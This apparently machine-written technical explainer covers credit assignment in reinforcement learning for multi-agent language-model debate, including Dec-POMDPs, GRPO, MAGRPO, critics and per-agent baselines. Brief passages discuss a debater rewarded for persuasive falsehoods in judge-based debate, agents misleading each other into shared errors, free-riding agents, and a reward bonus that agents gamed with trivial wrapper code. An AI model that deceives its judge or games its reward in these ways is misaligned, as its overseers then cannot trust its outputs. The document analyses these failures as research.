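# Credit assignment when language models are trained to debate for a shared accuracy reward

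## Debate as a team decision problem with partial observation

Multi-agent debate is a way to get a better answer from language models by asking several of them the same question. Each model writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, a simple rule, usually a majority vote, combines the last answers into one. At first researchers only prompted the models, without training them. Since 2024 several groups have trained models to debate using reinforcement learning, which samples the models' messages, scores the outcome and adjusts the models' weights to make messages that scored well more likely.

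A shared accuracy reward gives a whole debate a single score, based on whether the group ended up right. One agent may have found the answer, another may have copied it, and a third may have nearly talked both of them out of it, yet all three receive the same score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent or message contributed. It is older than language models, and most of the tools for it come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several learning programs can come to act well together. Applying those tools requires specifying exactly what sort of decision problem a debate is.

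### The procedure

The usual starting point is the debate procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024). For example, three copies of one model can debate for three rounds. In round 1, each agent sees only the question and writes a solution. In round 2, a program adds the other two agents' solutions to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. Round 3 does the same with the round-2 solutions. If the agents still disagree, the majority answer is used. The debate produces nine messages and one final answer.

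In the first version of their paper, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a prompt that asked each model to update its answer based on its peers' opinions with one that offered those opinions only as advice. With the advice wording, models were less likely to change their answers, debates took longer to settle, and the final answers were better.

The main experiments used GPT-3.5 with three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote among agents that did not communicate scored 75.0%, and debate scored 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the corresponding scores were 77%, 81% and 85%. The reported uncertainties for the word problems are up to about four points, so the gap between voting and debate is weak evidence that the discussion itself helped.

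One worked example in the paper shows why credit is hard to assign. Two agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 got the correct total, 595, in the first round and kept it. Agent 1 began with 225. In the second round it adopted agent 2's ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and got 560, and in the third round it reached 595. A score for the final answer marks the debate as a success but doesn't show how much each message contributed, and agent 2's opening message seems to have contributed most.

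### The formal model

The standard model for a team whose members each see only part of the situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it as a tuple; with a fixed number of rounds added, it is

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H \rangle .$$

Here $I$ is a finite set of agents and $S$ is a set of states. In each round, all agents act simultaneously, with agent $i$ choosing an action from $A_i$. The function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ gives the probability of the next state given only the current state and the joint action. The reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is a single number that every agent receives. $\Omega_i$ is the set of possible observations for agent $i$, $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, and $H$ is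 the number of rounds. Agent $i$ follows a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ contains only its own past observations and actions. The team seeks the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. With one agent, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, and if that agent also observes the state, it is a Markov decision process.

Debate fits this template as follows.

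| Element | In a debate |
|---|---|
| Agents $I$ | Three language models, possibly with the same weights |
| State $S$ | The question $q$, its correct answer $y^*$, and the transcript so far |
| Actions $A_i$ | Whole messages, reasoning and answer together |
| Observations $\Omega_i$ | The prompt: the question plus whichever earlier messages the program pastes in |
| Transition $T$ | Append this round's three messages to the transcript |
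| Reward $R$ | Zero until the last round, then one score for the final answers against $y^*$ |
| Horizon $H$ | Three rounds |

The transition is unusually simple because it deterministically appends what the agents wrote to the transcript. All the randomness comes from the draw of the question and the models' own sampling.

Treating each whole message as an action is a modelling decision. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one could equally treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. This gives far fewer actions to choose from at each step but far more steps. They use whole messages, partly because a reward for a single token is seldom informative, and say that the best way to model the problem remains open.

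### Which accuracy?

The table doesn't fully define the reward, because "the group is right" can mean several things. Suppose two of three agents give the right final answer. A reward based on the majority vote is 1, one based on the agents' mean accuracy is 2/3, and one that requires every agent to be right is 0.

| Final answers | Majority vote | Mean accuracy | All right | At least one right |
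|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right, wrong | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Published systems differ in which of these they use. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes a majority vote as the typical last step. In *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), Qiao, Chen and colleagues remove the vote to see how discussion affects each agent's own answer, and they reward answers in every round. *MADA-RL* (2026), a training method for small models, counts only the answers from the last round. "Debate accuracy" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

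This choice affects credit assignment. Under a majority vote, an agent's final answer changes the result only if exactly one of the other two agents is right. If each agent is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a three-way tie counts as a failure, this happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 48% when $p$ is 0.6 and 18% when $p$ is 0.9. As the agents improve, the vote carries less information about each of them. Under mean accuracy, a correct final answer from any agent always adds a third of a point.

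Credit is harder to assign in real debates than in the independent case. Du and colleagues found that their agents almost always converged on one answer. Once all three agents agree, changing any one final answer would not change the vote or the score, so the contributions that earned the point must come mostly from earlier rounds.

Mean accuracy is a common reward as long as every agent receives the mean. If each agent earns a point only for its own final answer, the problem becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$. The Dec-POMDP is the special case where all the $R_i$ are identical. A common reward gives a well-defined best joint policy, but separate rewards may not, so game theorists look instead for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An agent rewarded only for its own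 final answer has little reason to write a message that helps a peer correct its answer, unless that peer might later help it in return.

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses rewards that are "aligned but not fully identical across agents" so that agents will take on different roles. Calling a setup a game does not always mean that the rewards differ, however. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term cooperative stochastic game for teams that share one final score.

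### What the agents cannot see

In the system that Park and colleagues train, every agent reads every answer from earlier turns, but its observation is still partial. Three agents write their messages at the same time, so none can read the other two messages before finishing its own. Agents also cannot see how confident their peers are. When Du and colleagues asked their models directly for their confidence, the models reported high confidence in every answer, including facts on which copies of the same model contradicted each other.

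The most important hidden item is the correct answer, $y^*$. The answer to a maths problem follows from the question, which every agent has read, so an agent with unlimited computing power would know it and debate would be pointless. The decision model treats $y^*$ as unobserved in such cases because real agents cannot reliably work it out. For a question of fact, $y^*$ is hidden because the language model has not learned some of the information it needs to answer.

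On this view peers' messages are evidence about a hidden quantity. Qiao and colleagues put this as a form of Bayes' rule. Write $\omega_{\text{before}}$ for the odds that the agent's answer to a question is correct before it reads its peers' messages $m$, and $\omega_{\text{after}}$ for the odds once it has read them. Then

$$\log \omega_{\text{after}} = \log \omega_{\text{before}} + \log \frac{P(m \mid \text{correct})}{P(m \mid \text{incorrect})},$$

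with every probability taken for the question at hand.

The last term can be negative, in which case reading the others' messages makes a right answer less likely. The identity holds by definition, so it does not show that language models weigh evidence sensibly. Under the identity, the value of a message is the change it causes in another participant's chance of being right, which the final score does not measure directly.

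When all agents read the same transcript, they have the same information, and the problem is close to one with a single controller that writes three messages at a time, except that the agents sample independently. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2000) illustrates this difference with a menu. Suppose the best plan is to serve vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If one agent picks the drink and another picks the food, each independently at random, some guests will get vodka with cereal. Similarly, in round 1 of a debate, two copies of a model with identical prompts cannot arrange for one to try algebra while the other tries enumeration, so they differ only by chance.

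Agents often do not see the same information. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agent $i$ reads only the previous round's answers from a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(i)$ of the group. One variant in *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) adds a summariser whose output replaces the history in later rounds, so agents in those rounds cannot see details the summary omits. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), a small trained policy selects which peers each model should consult, while the debating models' weights stay fixed.

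When each agent sees only some of the others' messages, a message can take longer to have an effect. Suppose agent 2 reads agent 1, agent 3 reads agent 2, and there are no other links. Agent 1's first message reaches agent 2 in round 2, and agent 3 can learn of it only in round 3, through whatever agent 2 passed on. Agent 1's second message can never affect agent 3, because the debate ends before agent 2 can pass it on. The communication graph alone is enough to show that any rule crediting agent 1's second message for agent 3's final answer is wrong.

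Forgetting has a similar effect. An agent whose prompt holds only the previous round acts almost without memory, and Peshkin and colleagues cite an earlier result that, under partial observation, the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. Putting the whole transcript in the prompt does not fully solve this, because Du and colleagues observed that in long debates their models attended mainly to the most recent messages.

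### Why nobody solves the problem exactly

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, posted online 2013; journal version 2002) proves that there is no efficient general method for computing the best joint policy. With a fixed horizon, finding an optimal policy for a fully observed decision process is P-complete, so polynomial time suffices. With one agent and partial observation, the problem is PSPACE-complete. With two or more agents, it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time. A polynomial-time algorithm is therefore impossible in the multi-agent case, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time.

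The proof helps show why the problem is hard. Each agent has to commit in advance to a response for everything it might see, and those responses have to fit everything its partner might see. The proof uses a puzzle in which a huge grid must be covered with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, which then chooses a tile for it. The agents lose a point whenever their two tiles could not belong to one legal covering. Because neither agent knows which square the other has, they can be certain of never losing a point only if both policies encode the same complete covering, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle.

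This result explains why there is no exact general method to borrow. It does not show that training debaters is intractable, because it is a worst-case result and its proof depends on private observations, which debate with a fully shared transcript lacks. Debate would be far too large for an exact method anyway, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ possible messages of 200 tokens.

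### From one score to a gradient

Gradient methods avoid enumeration. They need only a way to sample debates, a score for each, and the probability that each model assigned to what it wrote. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights of agent $i$ and $J$ for the team's expected reward. The probability of a transcript is a product: the chance of drawing the question, times the probability of each message given what its author had read. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only agent $i$'s own messages depend on $\theta_i$, so

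$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}) \right],$$

where $o_{i,t}$ stands for everything in agent $i$'s prompt in round $t$. In words: run a debate, and make everything agent $i$ wrote more likely in proportion to the team's score. This is the policy gradient for one agent under a shared reward. Peshkin and colleagues proved that if every agent follows its own version of it at the same time, the result is the same, step for step, as gradient ascent on all the policies together. No agent needs to know the others' weights. When the agents are copies of one model, their gradients add up.

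The shared reward is therefore correct on average but noisy. Suppose agent 3's messages never affect anyone and the other two agents are right half the time. Agent 3's true gradient is zero, but in any batch of sampled debates, some of its messages will coincide with success and others with failure, and training will reinforce the ones that coincided with success. These updates cancel out only over very many samples. With more agents, each agent's reward depends on more factors outside its control.

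The other weakness is that gradient methods find local optima. Peshkin and colleagues discuss a small game in which agent 1 can take a safe branch worth 5, or a risky one where the two agents gain 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they do not. If agent 2 acts more or less at random, agent 1 does best to play safe. But once agent 1 always plays safe, agent 2's actions don't affect the reward, so no gradient pushes it to become predictable and the team stays at 5. The same could happen in a debate if an agent ignores its peers because their comments are poor, and the comments never improve because no agent acts on them.

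The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline $b$, a reference score, and use $R - b$ in place of $R$. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the message under evaluation, because

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid o)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

On a question that the team gets right 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.9 turns a success into a mild +0.1 and a failure into −0.9. The baseline may depend on the question and the transcript, and even on what the other agents wrote in the same round. The ideal quantity to multiply by is the advantage, the expected score given this message minus the expected score before the agent wrote it:

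$$A_{i,t} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \tau_{<t}, a_{i,t}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \tau_{<t}],$$

with $\tau_{<t}$ for the question and the transcript up to round $t$. Most of the methods for training debaters differ in how they estimate this number, or in what they use as a substitute.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, makes the update safer. It lets the trainer reuse a batch of samples for several small steps while limiting how far the policy moves. With $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid o) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)$, the ratio of the message's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises

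$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big).$$

Once the ratio has moved past the band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, there is nothing more to gain from pushing further. In practice language-model trainers often apply the ratio token by token. PPO normally gets its baseline from a value critic, a trained model that predicts future reward. (A critic agent, by contrast, is a debater whose job is to review the others' answers.)

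Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the value critic. It samples $G$ outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and sets

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)} .$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal. GRPO then uses the clipped PPO objective, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

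The method assumes that all $G$ outputs respond to the same prompt, which is true in round 1 of a debate. By round 2, each sampled debate has its own transcript, so two messages from the same agent may be replies to different things. Differences in their scores then reflect both the quality of the messages and chance differences between the transcripts. MAGRPO, the multi-agent version from Liu and colleagues, averages over whole sampled conversations.

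Training can also use information that the agents will not have during execution. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes it as the most common family of methods for cooperative teams. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent follows a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ that depends on its own observation, while the value critic may evaluate $V(s)$ or $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, using the full state and all agents' actions. The critic is discarded after training. In a debate, the full state includes the correct answer, so the critic could in principle use it even though the debaters cannot. Liu and colleagues doubt that such critics scale to action spaces as large as natural language, which is one reason they average over samples instead.

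### Agents, rounds and tokens

If three agents each write three 300-token messages, they make 2,700 token choices but receive only one score for all of them. It helps to separate the question of which agent deserves credit from the question of when the agent earned it.

The gem problem shows why answering one question does not answer the other. A single score for each agent would presumably favour agent 2 over agent 1, but it would give agent 1's answers of 225, 560 and 595 equal credit. Scoring each message by whether its answer was correct gives agent 1 credit only for its last message. It also gives agent 2 as much credit for repeating 595 in round 3 as for finding it in round 1, although finding it mattered more. Crediting agent 2's first message properly requires estimating what the team would have concluded without it. One way to do this is to replace that message and re-run the debate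 from that point in the transcript, as Chen and colleagues do.

Credit assignment is also a problem within a single message, though a milder one. A solution may contain nine sound steps and one blunder, and a method that assigns one advantage to the whole message reinforces or discourages all ten. Park and colleagues instead train a value function that estimates future reward at each token. This gives finer credit within the message but relies on another learned estimate.

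### Debate before a judge

Much of the AI safety literature uses "debate" to mean a game in which the debaters have opposed rewards rather than a shared one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question, possibly with the same answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. Each debater maximises its own chance of winning, so this is formally a stochastic game with $R_1 = -R_2$.

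If debaters are rewarded for winning, the judge's decision settles how to divide credit between them. However, one debater loses even when both give the correct answer, whereas a shared accuracy reward would reward both. Rewarding the winner also leaves unsolved the problem of assigning credit to individual statements within a debate.

The larger difference is where the reward comes from. Irving and colleagues wanted to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly, so their reward depends only on the judge's verdict and requires no known answer. Their method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. In their own small test, an image classifier that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, the classifier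 chose the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews mixed results for debates in natural language. One early experiment found no gain in judges' accuracy, but a later one found a gain on the same reading-comprehension questions, with judges who could not see the story at all.

A shared accuracy reward is scored by comparison with $y^*$, so the trainer must already have the answer. This is why the training work relies so heavily on mathematics, where a program can check a final number by matching text. Alternatively, a verifier model can estimate whether an answer is correct, as in Park and colleagues' system, but then the reward is only as accurate as the verifier.

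A debater competing before a judge can be rewarded for a false but convincing argument if its opponent fails to expose it. A shared reward removes this incentive, because an agent that talks its peers into a wrong answer lowers its own reward along with theirs. Models without this training can mislead one another. Du and colleagues found that some debates ended with every agent confidently affirming the same mistake.

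## Giving every agent the same final score

The simplest way to train a team on a shared reward is to give every agent the team's full score. Training then relies on averaging over many sampled conversations to separate useful messages from useless ones. Multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO) does this for language models. Liu and colleagues tested it on writing and coding, not debate, so their results are only indirect evidence about debaters, though the algorithm would apply to a debate unchanged.

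### One return, several updates

Suppose three debaters face one question and the trainer samples a group of $G = 4$ debates about it. In each round, every agent writes one message in each of the four debates, using only its own prompt. The trainer then computes a return for each debate $g$ from round $t$ onwards, $R_t^{(g)}$, by adding up the team's rewards from that round to the end. If the only reward comes after the last round, the return is the same for every round. The advantage is the return minus the group's average:

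$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g'=1}^{G} R_t^{(g')} .$$

Each agent $i$ then updates its own weights $\theta_i$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat{A}_t^{(g)} \log \pi_{\theta_i}\big(a_{i,t}^{(g)} \mid h_{i,t}^{(g)}\big).$$

Every message in a debate gets the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it. If three of the four debates end with the right answer, every message in those three gets +0.25. Every message in the failed debate gets −0.75, including those from an agent that answered correctly but was outvoted.

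In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, Liu and colleagues also divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation and clipped the probability ratio, as GRPO does. The published version drops both and has no penalty for drifting from the original model. The resulting method is close to the policy gradient that Peshkin and colleagues described in 2000. The revised text of *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies MAGRPO as exactly that method with a baseline computed from a group of samples.

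The group average includes the debate being scored, so strictly speaking it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the message it is used to evaluate. This only multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, which is three quarters here, and does not change its direction.

A bigger problem is that the four transcripts diverge after the first round, which adds noise to the comparison but does not bias it. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out the same problem with applying ordinary GRPO to a multi-agent workflow. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) forms its comparison groups separately for each agent and turn.

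Another remedy is to branch. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, describe a version of MAGRPO that draws $K$ joint responses from every history it reaches, then $K$ more from each of the resulting histories. Every comparison is then between replies to the same conversation, but the number of model calls for $n$ agents and $H$ rounds rises to

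$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}.$$

For three debaters, three rounds and $K = 8$, this takes 1,752 calls, compared with 72 for eight separate debates, but it reduces the variance of the first-round gradient by a factor of $K^H$ if all the samples are independent. According to a footnote in the paper, they usually aren't, because conversations that share a beginning tend to have similar outcomes.

### What the writing and coding experiments found

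For the writing tasks, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, worked in parallel without seeing each other's text. In the first task, one agent wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a longer one. In the second, each agent wrote half of a scientific paper's introduction from its abstract. The shared reward combined the relative lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words, but it did not measure whether a summary was true to the post.

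A pair of models trained with MAGRPO reached 94.5% of the maximum return on summaries, while the same pair without training reached 23.2% and a single untrained model of about their combined size reached 36.7%. Most of that gain seems to come from training on the reward, and little from training as a team. In the later actor-critic paper, Liu and colleagues trained the larger single model with GRPO on nearly the same reward, and it scored 91.7%, compared with 93.5% for MAGRPO. The pair had a clearer advantage in speed, answering in less than half the time.

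The coding tasks are more informative because unit tests check the result. One 3-billion-parameter agent wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, again without communicating. They trained on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which Liu and colleagues built from problems that can sensibly be split in two.

| System | Tests passed, HumanEval (%) | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval (%) |
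|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3B models in parallel, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3B models in sequence, untrained | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two 3B models, one round of discussion, untrained | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| MAGRPO, single turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

MAGRPO scores about 19 points higher than the untrained parallel pair on HumanEval and 31 points higher on CoopHumanEval. Single-turn MAGRPO scores below the trained single model on HumanEval and above it on CoopHumanEval. The multi-turn version also received error reports from a program that ran the code, so its lead over the single model partly reflects extra information. The setup closest to debate was an untrained round of discussion, in which each agent read the other's first attempt before revising. It did no better than working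 in parallel on HumanEval and barely better on CoopHumanEval. Chen, Sun and colleagues later used MAGRPO as a baseline for their message-replacement method.

### The case for a common reward

Liu and colleagues prefer a common reward partly for practical reasons. They argue that individual or role-specific rewards need careful design by hand, and that designers rarely justify their choices well. Conflicting rewards can also hinder coordination. If each agent learns independently for its own reward, its partners keep changing as they train, and training is not guaranteed to converge. With a common reward, the agents can specialise in whatever way helps the team.

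The coding results give some support to the claim about specialisation. In some solutions, the helper function held the core logic and the main function added backup code in case the helper failed. In others, the main function split up the problem and used the helper for one part. The reward did not specify either arrangement.

The reward still needed much hand design. It scored structure, then syntax, then tests, and added a bonus when the main function made proper use of the helper. On problems too small to split, the bonus pushed the agents towards a main function that merely wrapped the helper. In the later paper, Liu and colleagues added a deduction for calling the helper and discarding its result. Debate over questions with known answers should need less hand design, since the team's score can just be whether the answer is right.

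The convergence argument is also weaker than it may sound, because a team with a common reward can still settle in a poor local optimum. And backup code makes free-riding possible, because the helper earns the team's full test score even when its own function is useless.

### How often one answer decides the vote

A small calculation shows how weak the common signal can be. Suppose three debaters are each right with probability 0.7, independently of one another, and the team is right when at least two of them are. The team is then right with probability

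$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784 .$$

If agent 1 is right, the team needs only one more right answer and succeeds with probability $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. If agent 1 is wrong, both of the others must be right, which has probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so agent 1 is rewarded for about half of its wrong answers. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.42, is the chance that agent 1's vote decides the result.

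With nine debaters, agent 1 decides the vote only if the other eight split evenly:

$$\binom{8}{4} \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3^4 \approx 0.14 .$$

The team now succeeds 94% of the time when agent 1 is right and 81% of the time when agent 1 is wrong, so training rewards about four out of five of agent 1's wrong answers. Each additional pair of debaters cuts the chance of a deciding vote by at least another 16%.

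To compare this signal with its noise, imagine that a single parameter controls how likely agent 1 is to be right. (Formally, it is the log-odds of a right answer.) Let $X$ be 1 if agent 1 is right and 0 otherwise, let $p = 0.7$, and let the baseline $b$ be the expected team score. One debate then gives the gradient estimate $(R - b)(X - p)$, and its average is

$$p(1-p) \times \text{(chance of deciding the vote)} .$$

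With three debaters, the average is 0.088 and the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 0.22. With nine, the average (the signal) is two thirds smaller, at 0.029, while the standard deviation (the noise) is only about a quarter smaller, at about 0.16.

One measure of this is how many sampled debates it takes to bring the standard error of the gradient estimate down to half the true gradient.

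| Reward given to agent 1 | Three debaters | Nine debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 3 | 3 |
| The team's mean accuracy | 11 | 35 |
| The majority vote is right | 25 | 132 |

Real trainers average over many questions at once, so they don't need 132 debates about each. But a vote among nine agents still needs about five times as many samples as a vote among three for equally reliable updates. Mean accuracy is a considerably less noisy reward than the vote. The agent's own accuracy is even less noisy, but using it as the reward removes the incentive to help peers.

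Correlated answers make it even harder to tell which agent deserves credit. Suppose that in half of all debates agents 2 and 3 copy agent 1, and that in the other half all three answer independently as before. Each agent is still right 70% of the time. The team succeeds in 95.5% of the debates where a given agent is right and 24.5% of those where it is wrong, a gap of 0.71 that is the same for all three agents. Records of which agents were right and whether the team succeeded therefore don't distinguish agent 1 from the two that copy it.

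Their real contributions are very different. Correcting agent 1's answer raises the team's chance of success by the full 0.71, because in half the debates the others would follow it. Correcting agent 2's final answer raises it by only 0.21, because in the copying half the other two would outvote any change. The policy gradient separates these cases only when averaged over many debates. It compares what agent 2 wrote with what it might have written from the same prompt, which already contains agent 1's message. In each individual debate, both agents receive the same advantage, so when discussion ends in near-total agreement, nearly all of a final answer's advantage is noise.

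### Replacing the group average with a value critic

One repair keeps the shared reward and changes the baseline. Despite their earlier doubts about value critics, Liu and colleagues went on to build two methods that use a language model as the critic. In CoLLM-CC, one centralised critic reads every agent's history and estimates the team's future reward, $V(\mathbf{h}_t)$. Every agent's update then uses

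$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}_{t+1}) - V(\mathbf{h}_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. CoLLM-DC instead gives each agent a decentralised critic, which estimates value from that agent's history alone.

In a debate, $V$ would be roughly the team's current chance of success. If the critic estimates it at 0.6 before the first round, 0.8 after it and 0.7 after the second, and the team then gets the answer right, the three rounds earn +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3 with no discount. MAGRPO would have given all three the same positive number. The centralised critic therefore helps identify when the team made progress, but not which agent made it, since $\delta_t$ is still the same for every agent. Decentralised critics do give agents different numbers, but the differences come from what each agent has seen, not from an estimate of what it contributed.

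Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the two writing tasks, coding, and two construction tasks in Minecraft. The construction scores measure how much the blocks overlap with the target structure.

| Task | Turns | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (return, %) | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions (return, %) | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Code (tests passed, %) | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
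| Building words (overlap, %) | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house under attack (overlap, %) | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

MAGRPO, the centralised critic and the decentralised critics did about equally well on single-turn tasks with smoothly varying rewards. Coding has a harsher reward, because one wrong token can break a program. On coding, MAGRPO eventually matched the centralised critic but took about 5,000 training steps to settle, while the centralised critic took about 2,000. The decentralised critics oscillated late in training. On the two four-turn tasks, the decentralised critics failed to converge, and MAGRPO fell well behind the centralised critic on one of them.

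The proposed explanation for the decentralised critics' difficulties is that each critic is given only its own agent's history while the other agents' behaviour keeps changing, so the value of a given history changes too. This problem should be milder in a debate where everyone reads the full transcript, because each local history then contains almost everything in the joint history. The case for using a centralised critic instead of Monte Carlo returns (the sampled team scores that MAGRPO uses directly) may apply better to debate. Debate typically has two or three rounds and a single right-or-wrong score at the end, so it is more like the coding and building tasks than the writing ones.

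This is weak evidence for a general ranking. The coding test set had only 16 problems, so each was worth about six percentage points, and each building task had two test structures. In Minecraft, branching over four turns took so much computation that MAGRPO could draw only two samples per history instead of four. Training with critics took longer on the coding task, at 11.1 hours on an H200 graphics processor for CoLLM-CC and 13.4 for CoLLM-DC, compared with 4.5 for MAGRPO.

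*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds an explicit model of each agent's beliefs about its context. It reports better results on Minecraft, web search and tool use than plain actor-critic training, especially over many turns.

### A separate baseline for each agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different fault in the common baseline. In many teams, some agents speak more often than others. The paper's search team has a verifier that decides whether more evidence is needed, a search agent that the verifier can call, and an answer agent. If the verifier calls the search agent mostly in runs that go badly, the search agent's messages get lower scores than the team's average.

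Suppose three of five attempts at a question succeed, and the search agent acts once in a successful attempt and three times across the two failures. GRPO's common mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so the search agent gets one advantage of +0.82 and three of −1.22. These average −0.71, regardless of how good its messages are. By the baseline identity, this offset cancels over enough samples, but until then it makes the updates larger and noisier.

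Dr. MAS computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ only over the steps where agent $k$ acted, and uses

$$A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

In the example, the search agent's own mean is 0.25 and its advantages become +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which average zero. More generally, Feng and colleagues show that a common mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ multiply the typical squared size of agent $k$'s gradient by

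$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

apart from a correction term that they find to be usually small. Normalising per agent sets this factor to 1.

They tested it on mathematics, with a solver and a verifier that could ask for another attempt, and on question answering with the search team. In mathematics, Dr. MAS raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.2 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and on whether the agents shared weights. In three of the four search configurations, the gain was about 1 to 2.5 points. In the fourth, which used a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each role, the team trained with GRPO stopped calling the search agent and scored 28.0%, well below the 42.1% of a single trained agent. Dr. MAS scored 43.8%.

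That one failure accounts for most of the 15.2% improvement on search reported in the paper's abstract. The figure is a relative gain pooled over all four configurations, and without the collapsed run it falls to about 5%. The method looks most valuable for preventing an occasional collapse. In the configuration that collapsed, using only each agent's own mean brought the score back to 39.1%, and using only its own standard deviation brought it back to 42.9%, so the scale of the updates seems to have mattered more than the offset.

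In a standard debate, where every agent speaks once per round and every debate has three rounds, each agent's messages come with the same set of scores, so $\mu_k = \mu$ and $\sigma_k = \sigma$, and Dr. MAS reduces to GRPO. The two methods can differ when debates stop early or when some agents speak only on request. Even then, Dr. MAS gives all of an agent's messages in one run the same advantage, and Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems their method doesn't solve.

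## When one agent stops contributing

A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding, where an agent collects the shared reward while contributing almost nothing, among five failures that recur in published systems. The familiar explanation from economics is that people slack off in a team when they bear the whole burden of their own effort but share its benefits. This applies to agents only if effort is penalized. If all agents receive exactly the same reward and there is no penalty for effort, an agent that lowers the team's score lowers its own reward by the same amount, so it never gains by doing less.

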